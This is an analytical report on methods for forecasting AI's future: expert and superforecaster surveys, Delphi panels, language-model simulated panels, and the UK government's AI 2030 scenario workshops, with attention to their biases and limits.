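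The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent and, assuming it arrives by then, gave even odds that it arrives by 2050. News reports tend to give 2050 as the experts' date without mentioning that assumption. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens in the late 2050s, since the experts' conditional chance rises from 50 percent in 2050 to 75 percent in 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent and, under the same assumption, gave even odds that it arrives by 2047.

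The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the people who answered both times, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Metaculus, which anyone can join, offers no such assurance. In 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3, its users predicted that AGI was about 50 years away. By early 2026, they predicted it would arrive around 2033. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* warns that a crowd's predicted date can shift only because different people are forecasting, and tracks named individuals instead.

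The Metaculus date also depends on an unusual test. To count as AGI on the site's main question, one system must pass a long Turing test against expert judges, answer exam questions across many subjects, write programs like those set in job interviews, and assemble a model car from its instructions. Because the system needs all four abilities, the date depends on which one takes longest to achieve. A user who expects AI to do all office work by 2029 but thinks robot hands will be clumsy until 2036 should answer 2036. If the labour ministry uses that date in its scenarios of office work, it will be seven years later than the user expects for that work.

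Small differences in wording matter on other Metaculus questions too. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns a Millennium Prize Problem, like the LEAP question, but counts only results that AI reaches without human help and that are published in a peer-reviewed journal. Before the autumn of 2026, its median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

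### The record up to late 2026

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. The table compares some forecasts from his review and from LEAP with what happened.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
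| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| US work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public did worst, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

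Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new pace held. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. When AI improves exponentially, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one sooner than it seems.

The time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 suggest that the panel was still making the first mistake. The best model's 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours by 2030, which is 2.4 doublings. At the 2019 to 2025 pace of one doubling every seven months, this would take about 17 months, ending in September 2027. If it took until the end of 2030, each doubling would need almost two years. The experts' forecast for 2026 showed no matching slowdown,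 and METR's new measurement nearly reached that forecast before the survey closed.

Some of the other misses have more ordinary explanations. For example, part of the panellists' error in forecasting AI's share of work hours came from the question's background notes, which gave a starting figure of 2 percent. A later version of the source study raised that figure to about 4 percent.

Forecasts for a single year look better than Todd's review suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, partly because some forecasters expected companies to hide high scores. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on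 employment or GDP. A ministry that responded to the forecasting record by making everything in its scenarios happen sooner would introduce errors where the forecasters had been right.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress even in their own field. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat their score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the Institute's summary differs greatly from the full report. But an Institute analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

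### Weighting forecasters by their record

Murphy and colleagues hope that short-run accuracy will help policymakers decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. A scenario builder could already give more weight to the people whose forecasts on FrontierMath and revenue came closest. A forecaster's record is a better guide to skill than reputation, and LEAP's record is on AI, whereas superforecasters earned theirs mostly in geopolitics.

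It is hard to tell how much this record proves. On the Olympiad question, experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Four equally lopsided results would raise the odds to nearly 200 to 1 if they were independent. But recent questions about mathematics tests, programming tests and time horizons nearly all depended on whether fast progress would continue. If the four results had one common cause, the odds would stay near 3.7 to 1. Anyone who expected everything to go faster would have a good record from these 18 months, and would keep it until progress slowed.

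The inference is weaker still for events further in the future. Superforecasters proved their skill on events less than a year away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Over longer periods, a modest error about the rate of progress compounds. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year and about 33,000-fold in five years. If it doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year and about 380-fold in five. Two forecasters with similar records for 2026 could therefore hold views that imply very different outcomes for 2031.

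Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy is still useful when the team needs a single number, such as a date or the odds of each scenario, provided the weights are modest and come from questions on the same subject. The company leaders have forecast AI's abilities fairly accurately, probably in part because they see models before anyone else does, but that doesn't show they can predict how quickly hospitals or law firms will change. Weights are a poor way to decide which scenarios to write, because some of the experts who misjudged AI's mathematics by giving the Millennium question 30 percent or less may still be right that workplaces will change slowly.

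Scenarios also depend on conditional forecasts, for which track records are scarce. For example, the ministry needs to know how many offices would cut staff by 2035 if AI could do most office tasks by 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Institute tested AI forecasters around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Track records for human forecasters are also hard to build, because a panel can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true.

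## Delphi panels, questionnaires and simulated experts

A Delphi panel lets experts influence one another without meeting. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. According to a critical analysis by RAND, the technique originated there in the late 1940s, and hundreds of published studies have used it since. Scenario teams like it because it can bring scattered opinions close to a single date or ranking, but that agreement may come from either learning or conformity.

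### A Delphi study round by round

Suppose the labour ministry asks five experts in which year AI will reliably do most office tasks. In round 1, each expert gives a year and a short reason. The moderator reports the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. With five answers, the quartiles are the second and fourth in order of year. Experts whose answers fall outside that range explain why, and everyone reads the explanations before the next round begins.

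| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2028 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Expert B | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 |
| Expert C | 2036 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Expert D | 2048 | 2042 | 2039 |
| Expert E | 2060 | 2048 | 2042 |
| Median | 2036 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Middle half | 2032–2048 | 2034–2042 | 2035–2039 |

The middle half has narrowed from 16 years to 4, and the ministry could report that its experts agree on about 2036. But these figures come from a mechanical rule, under which everyone moves halfway to the median in each round:

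x′ = x + w(m − x), with w = ½

Here x is an expert's old answer, x′ the new one, m the median and w the share of the distance that the expert moves. The rule leaves the median unchanged and shrinks every gap to 1 − w of its former size, even if no expert reads a reason or learns anything about offices.

Now suppose expert E explains that AI will go on making rare errors that no test catches, and the others find this convincing. Their second answers might be 2046, 2048, 2050 and 2054, with E still at 2060. This panel also converges, but its median moves 14 years towards E's answer. Such a shift is better evidence of learning than a narrower range, although a bad argument can also persuade people.

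By round 3 in the table, nobody names a date after 2042. A team that saw only the final answers would have little reason to write a scenario in which AI still needs constant checking in 2050, so teams should keep the first-round answers too.

### Gordon and Helmer's panels

RAND used the method for a broad look at the future in the early 1960s. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, with questions about developments up to 50 years ahead. On average, 14 or 15 people per panel replied in each round.

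The science panel began by listing 49 inventions that the world needed and could have within 50 years. In round 2 the members spread their probabilities for each invention over a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member gave it an even chance of happening. In rounds 3 and 4 Gordon and Helmer sent back the items still in dispute and asked members who had given unusual dates for their reasons. The table gives the median for two of these items, with the middle half of answers in brackets.

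| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median forecast for personality drugs moved 67 years in two rounds. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question because they suspected that people were reading it differently, and some members had left the panel while others had joined. They guessed that the clearer wording had helped narrow the ranges, but they could not tell what had moved the medians.

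On the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five eighths of its original width. The automation panel converged least, with its range shrinking to 73 percent of the original. The rule in the invented example gives exactly five eighths if everyone moves three eighths of the way to the median, so the overall figure cannot show whether anyone learned anything. It probably also overstates how readily the panels agreed, because Gordon and Helmer dropped some questions on which the first answers were far apart and the subject seemed unimportant.

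The final ranges were wider for events further in the future. When the median date was x years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about ⅔x to 1⅔x years ahead. If the ministry's panel followed the same pattern in 2026 and gave a median of 2035, the middle half of its answers would run from 2032 to 2041. A team could use this pattern as a rough check on a panel that reports much closer agreement.

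### From medians to future worlds

Gordon and Helmer turned the answers into short sketches of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. They picked the most significant developments whose median dates fell before each year and described them as facts. By 1984 there would be 4.3 billion people, a permanent base on the Moon, automatic translation, and machines that took some management decisions. By 2000 there would be 5.1 billion people, large-scale ocean farming and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". For 2100 they no longer claimed consensus and listed what thoughtful people considered conceivable.

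Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In round 3 the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that "understand" meant being able to answer questions printed in English. In round 4 the median was 1990, and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. They present this as an example of better wording leading to agreement, which it may well be. But three quarters of the panel now expected the machine by 2000, and no such machine existed then. The quarter who had said 2025 or later in round 3 were much closer, but the final range no longer reflected their view.

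The population forecasts were too low. The world had about 4.8 billion people in 1984 and 6.1 billion in 2000, and in 2022 it reached 8 billion, the figure in the sketch of 2100. The panel had expected growth to fall well below the past trend, mainly because people would accept birth control.

The sketches also omitted a disagreement that would have interested a labour ministry. Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that measures such as retraining and new kinds of jobs would prevent the worst. Gordon and Helmer left unemployment out of the sketches for 1984 and 2000 and raised it only in their own comments afterwards, warning that an automated economy might need only the ablest people. They could have used the split to write two scenarios for 2000, one with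 upheaval and one without.

One objection to the study was that its emphasis on medians was unfair to the lone forecaster who might be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi rejects an unusual opinion only if its holder fails to justify it to the others. But they conceded that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, even if that required another round.

### Learning or conformity

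Anonymity removes some of the pressures of a meeting, because nobody has to contradict a famous colleague or back down in public. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a milder "anonymous social pressure" remains, because members still see what the majority thinks.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments in which RAND tested the procedure in 1968. Groups answered factual questions to which the experimenters knew the answers. Anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make it less accurate. This is good evidence for using Delphi instead of a committee when someone in the group is likely to know roughly the right answer. Such people may revise their estimates less than those who are guessing. On the date of AGI, however, the panellist who revises least may be no better informed than the others.

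The gap between AI experts and superforecasters persisted in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which suggests that argument alone does not always produce agreement. The tournament is only loosely comparable to Delphi, because that gap was between two groups, while Gordon and Helmer measured the spread within each panel. Still, when a Delphi panel on AI converges within a few weeks, its organisers should examine what changed people's minds.

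News between rounds can also change panelists' answers. Gordon and Helmer's war panel estimated the chance of a major war in June 1963 and again in January 1964. Nobody who answered both times raised their estimate of the chance of war within ten years, and the typical person cut it by a fifth. Gordon and Helmer thought events in those seven months had probably caused much of the change. Panels on AI face the same problem if a new model comes out between rounds.

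Organisers who plan ahead can separate some of these causes. They can track each panellist from round to round, so that they don't mistake people dropping out for people changing their minds, and ask everyone who revises an answer to say why. They could also show half the panel only the group's figures and the other half only the reasons. If both halves converge equally, the reasons probably have little effect.

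### Recent studies of AI

In 2025, Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI's future. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a newer and much larger Delphi study. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, and 214 of the experts completed every round. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new precautions, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

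| Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions. A scenario writer could compare the estimates with and without precautions to decide which dangers a government in the story is able to reduce. For example, the experts thought precautions would more than halve the danger from competition but would have less effect on the centralisation of power. But the organisers described the precautions in one sentence, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

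"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion and a global collapse of democracy. A writer who bases a scenario of mass death on the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks has chosen one meaning that many of the experts may not have intended.

The writer also cannot combine the figures into a chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which nobody asked the panel to estimate. The 18 risks overlap heavily. For instance, the definition of dangerous capabilities includes cyberattack skills, so a single attack could count under two headings. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent.

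Three rounds did not produce general agreement. The experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, and when each could pick three top concerns from the full list, only 27 percent chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. The organisers found that the experts disagreed mostly over facts when judging who is vulnerable, and mostly over values when judging who is responsible. Sarma and colleagues, who argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, want forecasters to draw this distinction. New evidence could settle a dispute over which industries are exposed, but a dispute over whether chip owners should be held responsible for misuse may need a scenario for each side.

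The panel's purpose limited its range of members. The organisers recruited people who work on harms from AI, some of whom nominated themselves. People who think these harms are exaggerated have less reason to enter that field or to volunteer. Only 4 percent of those who named an employer worked at a leading AI company.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2023) tied a questionnaire more directly to scenario writing. Experts from the public and private sectors rated possible features of advanced AI for likelihood and impact. The ratings fed into a framework that uses morphological analysis to build alternative futures. Respondents were uncertain about a future dominated by one powerful AI agent and more confident that many AI systems would interact. They also worried about AI that fails to share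 human goals or seeks influence.

Ratings like these help a team choose its critical uncertainties, but they do not show which outcomes are likely to occur together. If experts give two outcomes a 50 percent chance each, the chance that both happen could be anything from zero to 50 percent. To find out, the team has to ask experts about pairs of outcomes, which takes far more questions.

### Language models as panellists

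Some researchers have replaced the experts with a language model, partly because there are so many questions to answer. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) builds scenarios of Germany's energy transition from 15 factors with three possible outcomes each. Its method, Cross-Impact Balance, needs a score from −3 to +3 for how strongly each outcome of one factor helps or hinders each outcome of another. That makes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. A human panel that spent one minute on each would need more than 31 hours.

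The method adds up the support that each outcome receives from the rest of a scenario. It keeps the scenario only if, for every factor, no other outcome would receive more support than the chosen one. For example, it rejects the ministry's combination of reliable AI and offices that keep most of their staff if reliable AI scores +1 for nearly empty offices and −1 for staffed ones, and nothing else affects offices. If both scores are zero, the two outcomes tie and the method can keep the combination. A small change in one judgement can therefore rule out the future that economic skeptics expect.

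Ross and Ross had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts, one each on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They told it to make the experts argue and not agree too quickly, but for every item it had to record one consensus and a reason. Simulated panels then chose a preferred path from the results and turned it into numbers for an energy model. If Gemini's output was wrong about, say, public resistance to power lines, the same mistake could affect the scenarios, the choice between them and the final figures.

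Ross and Ross defend the approach on practical grounds. It costs far less than a series of workshops, so a small project can include more factors. A team can rerun it with different experts or assumptions, and a person can overrule it at any stage. It also produces a transcript of more than 250,000 words in which readers can trace the stated reason for each score, whereas human workshops rarely document dissent. The transcript makes errors easier to find, but a plausible reason does not prove that the score is right, or even that the reason produced it.

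Simulated experts have barely been tested against real ones so far. In *AI-Delphi*, Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT answer questions on the future of work and of higher education in Brazil as well-known figures, among them the economist Thomas Piketty and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. One of the real experts then reviewed the answers given in his name and agreed with 85 percent of them. Nóbrega and colleagues accept that one person is too few to generalise from. The figure also lacks a baseline, since he might have agreed with most of the answers given in someone else's name. A stronger test would have real experts answer the questions before seeing the model's answers. In *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, Mueller, Thoring and colleagues (2024) tried several uses of ChatGPT, including a "clone" of a human expert, and concluded that it can add perspectives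 to a panel but cannot replace individual experts.

A more serious objection is that personas played by one model share the same training, so they may not be independent. Nóbrega and colleagues argue that giving the personas different professions and ways of reasoning can keep a panel both diverse and independent. The diversity is useful when a team is listing factors, since a simulated union leader and a simulated banker will raise different points. But if the model lacks information about a recent development or wrongly estimates how quickly firms adopt software, all its personas may share the error, and their agreement adds little evidence.

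*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as both the organiser and every panellist. The researchers gave each panellist a random nationality, education and career, ran five rounds and repeated the whole study three times. They considered the bandwagon effect negligible because no panellist had a stronger personality than another. But panellists that share a model can agree from the start, without any pressure. Repeating the study shows how stable the model's answers are, but the model can give the same wrong answer each time.

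Simulated experts may still give good answers. If AI now forecasts as well as superforecasters, a good model may be a better source than a hastily assembled human panel. The team should then count it as one good source, however many personas it is given. Cross-impact scores may be harder for a model to get right, because they require estimating how one development would affect another, and AI forecasters have been weak on conditional questions of this kind.

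A ministry could still have several models from different developers do most of the scoring, and send its experts the scores on which the models disagree and any score that decides whether a scenario is kept. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, so the experts should also score a random sample of the remaining pairs before they see the models' answers.

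## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios, built from expert workshops

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises UK ministers on scientific evidence and has a team that studies possible futures. It has twice written scenarios of AI in 2030. It wrote the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023, when the government was preparing for that November's AI Safety Summit, but didn't publish the full report until April 2025. It published the second, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026. Officials have used the first set to test policies, and GO-Science wants all departments to use the second as a shared baseline.

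Both sets of scenarios combine expert workshops with morphological analysis. The reports describe the method in enough detail for readers to tell most of the experts' choices from those of the GO-Science team.

### Five uncertainties with two extremes each

More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in the 2023 workshops or reviewed drafts. The team used their discussions and its own reading to list 27 uncertain factors, from chip shortages to public trust. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties and wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each.

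| | Low end in 2030 | High end in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight | A first AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | A few large companies control the best systems | Start-ups and open-source developers compete with them |
| Safety | Companies deploy AI before testing it fully | Safeguards work and keep pace with AI |
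| Use | AI has little place in daily life and the public dislikes it | AI is part of daily life and the public likes it |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and conflict is common | Countries share resources and align their rules |

GO-Science admits that two outcomes per factor are unrealistically few, but it needed to keep the number of combinations manageable. Each outcome also bundles several things, which excludes some futures before anyone has checked the combinations. For example, high use comes with public approval and low use with public hostility, so a country where AI use is high but most people resent it fits neither outcome.

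Expert opinion probably mattered most for the scenarios with the most capable AI. GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a companion paper written for the summit, reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. A team that relied on those dates might have left AGI out of scenarios for 2030. But the experts GO-Science consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, or said "never", and several at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Those answers are a good reason to include AGI by 2030 as an outer bound, but not to treat it as likely.

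The same paper warns that many people who think AGI is near have a commercial interest in it, and this warning applies to GO-Science's own sources. Of the 29 outside experts named in the 2025 report, six worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Even if they disagreed with one another, they had the same employer and could see the same unreleased models, so they were less independent than six people from six companies. Only one of the 29, Anton Korinek, was an economist. Twenty government bodies also contributed, including the Treasury and the intelligence agency GCHQ, but not the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs unemployment benefits and job centres.

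### From 32 combinations to 13

Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other factors and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13.

There are 40 such pairs of outcomes to check, and each pair the team rejects removes eight of the 32 combinations. A few judgements can therefore remove most of the combinations. For example, if the factors were numbered 1 to 5 and the high ends of neighbouring factors could never occur together (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, or 4 with 5), those four exclusions would leave only 13 combinations. GO-Science does not list the pairs or combinations it rejected, so outsiders can't check whether one doubtful judgement removed eight combinations.

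The report shows which outcomes the workshop experts thought fitted together best. They linked high capability with control by a few companies, because the largest models need so much computing power. They also linked it with weak safety, because safeguards tend to lag behind new abilities, and with low cooperation, because powerful AI could start an arms race. They thought high use went with control by a few companies, strong safety and high cooperation.

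### What the vote selected

Experts then voted on the 13 remaining combinations to help choose the final five. The 2025 report says the five had to be "sufficiently diverse and interesting", while the 2026 report describes them as the most "diverse and informative". Neither report gives the number of voters, the form of the ballot or the results.

| Step | Experts | GO-Science team |
|---|---|---|
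| Choosing the uncertainties | Discussed factors in workshops | Reviewed the literature and formed five groups |
| Setting the extremes | Supplied evidence and opinions | Wrote two outcomes for each factor |
| From 32 to 13 | Judged which outcomes fit together | Ran the checks and struck out 19 combinations |
| From 13 to 5 | Voted | Used the vote to settle on five |
| Writing the stories | Advised and reviewed drafts | Wrote them, without new UK policies or benign futures |

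The team scored each finished scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five factors.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

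A vote for diverse scenarios can include unlikely ones. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers build highly capable AI agents before the big companies do, but *Future risks of frontier AI* reports that most of the experts consulted did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading companies. A vote on likelihood might have dropped this scenario. It was still worth writing, because a government that can regulate three large companies may not know what to do about thousands of anonymous developers.

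Diversity is also hard to vote for, because it is a property of a whole set of scenarios, and there are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13. If each expert marked a few favourites, the five with the most votes could be much alike, and somebody would have to adjust the list.

None of the five final scenarios combines high capability with control by a few companies, weak safety and low cooperation. This is surprising because the experts had linked those three outcomes most strongly with high capability. Both scenarios in which a few companies control very capable AI have high safety scores. There was some tension in the missing combination, since the experts also thought that control by a few companies would make cooperation easier. Even so, a ministry that used the five scenarios to prepare for powerful AI would not have tested its plans against the combination that the experts' reasoning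 suggested.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, chose the scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025) by how useful they would be to policymakers, which is a different test from a vote for diversity. Two futures in which different companies dominate may look diverse but call for the same policy, so a team choosing by usefulness could drop one of them. The drawback is that the team has to guess which decisions policymakers will face, and it may leave out a scenario that raises an unexpected one.

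### No benign futures

The team left new UK government action out of every scenario so that officials could test their own policies against all five. Most experts thought that governments would have to act to control the risks of AI, so the team excluded any largely benign scenario. GO-Science says that this exclusion was deliberate and that better futures are plausible, and it sketches one separately.

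The scenarios could leave out UK policy and still include a future that goes well, because other governments might act, companies might be careful, or the technology might prove easier to control than people feared. The experts also thought that strong safety, high use and high cooperation would support one another, which suggests a fairly favourable future, but no scenario in the set has all three.

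The drawback is clearest in the scores for global cooperation, none of which is above 3. The report finds, as "a consistent theme of the scenarios", that problems are harder to manage when governments' measures are not global, and it recommends international collaboration as a policy that governments are unlikely to regret. That may be good advice, but the scenarios cannot show how much cooperation would help, because none of them depicts a highly cooperative future.

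GO-Science also warns that the experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly, to be ready for the summit, and may have missed some evidence or perspectives. It expected parts of them to become outdated quickly, and some did. In "AI Disappoints", investors flee and many start-ups fail in an "AI bust" in 2025. But according to the 2026 report, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The scenario's successor moves the crash to 2028.

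### What 32 members of the public thought

After developing its five scenarios, GO-Science tested public reactions to them. The research company Thinks held discussions with 32 people in three places. Each person attended one workshop in person and another online, and participants considered the risks, opportunities and plausibility of every scenario. Their views did not shape the scenarios and appear in a separate chapter of the report.

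The participants wanted safety to come before ability. They thought job losses were inevitable and preferred "AI Disappoints" to the other scenarios because, as one put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

Participants also found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, which GO-Science attributes partly to the design of the scenarios. The organisers repeatedly reminded them that the scenarios left out positive futures on purpose. Participants never saw a full scenario of a future that went well, so it is unknown how they would have weighed one. They also ranked only four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints on AI. The list left out global cooperation, and "constraints" included laws and regulation, which the scenarios had not treated as an uncertainty.

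GO-Science says the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. Holding it earlier might have changed the scenarios. Mass unemployment was among the participants' main fears, but jobs became a separate uncertainty only in 2026, after peer reviewers had commented on the previous list of uncertainties.

### The second round

For the 2026 edition, the team rewrote its evidence from scratch, using published research, workshops and peer review. It kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement, which had been part of "use". It also moved limits on data and computing power from "access" to "capability", and renamed "safety" to "security" and "use" to "adoption".

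GO-Science says it used the same method as before but describes no new shortlist or vote. Six factors with two extremes each would have given 64 combinations. Instead, the team developed four of the new scenarios from old ones and added a fifth.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
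| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The sixth uncertainty makes the scenarios much more useful to a labour ministry. AI is equally capable in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and businesses adopt it widely in both. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work. If adoption and job losses still shared one scale, these two scenarios would look almost the same.

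The team also dropped the ban on favourable futures by adding "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, public services improve and AI systems generally act as intended, although many workers lose skills they no longer practise. However, the scenario does assume some UK policy, because its safety comes partly from standards agreed by allies, including the UK and the other Five Eyes countries. An official who tests a plan for international standards against this scenario will find that the UK has already agreed some.

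"Take-Off" fills the gap in the 2023 scenarios. In it, a few actors control very capable AI, safety is poor and countries are in an arms race, as the first workshops had suggested. The team merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into it and cut its main predecessor's safety score from 4 to 1. In 2023 GO-Science treated superintelligence only as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030. Now one of the five main scenarios includes AI that outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task and helps to build its own successors.

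The advisers also changed. The 2026 report names 16 outside experts. Four had helped with the first round, and only one worked at Google DeepMind. The economist Diane Coyle joined Korinek, and another reviewer, Hamish Hobbs, was lead author of the OECD's AI scenarios. The acknowledgements credit the outside experts with reviewing drafts or giving advice, and 13 government bodies with contributing to the workshops. If the work was divided this way, the outside experts could more easily correct the scenarios than propose different ones. The Department for Work and Pensions is again missing from the list of government bodies, even though labour displacement now has its own scale.

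### Old axes in a new round

Keeping the old uncertainties saved work and helped officials who had already used the first set of scenarios. An annex pairs each new scenario with the closest earlier one and explains the main changes, so a department can see which parts of an old plan need reviewing.

Scores for the older and newer scenarios are hard to compare because GO-Science sets each scale relative to the AI of the day and the time left until 2030. "AI 'Wild West'" scored 3 for capability, while its successor, "Open Frontier", scores 1 even though its AI is more capable. The AI in "Open Frontier" writes nearly all code and can run a cyberattack lasting weeks, whereas the AI in "Wild West" was known mainly for convincing text, voices and video. The annex also mistakenly gives "Slow Burn" an access score of 2, but the scenario itself has 3.

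Reusing the 2023 uncertainties also limits what the new scenarios can cover. The team reviewed them and decided that they still covered the main questions. It concedes that they do not focus on social effects such as loneliness and inequality, which appear only as consequences of adoption or job losses. It also says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, but trust has no scale of its own. A workshop that chose its uncertainties from scratch might have added one.

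The revision did allow for one kind of future that the 2023 scale for use could not represent. In "Transformation Economy", nearly everyone uses AI while large crowds protest against it.

But the new set no longer includes a future in which AI is very capable but little used. In the old set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" combined the highest capability score with a use score of 2. In 2026, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, although GO-Science accepts that laws, costs or habits could keep adoption of very capable AI low. The economic skeptics in Sarma and colleagues' review expect this missing future, and a labour ministry would need to add it.

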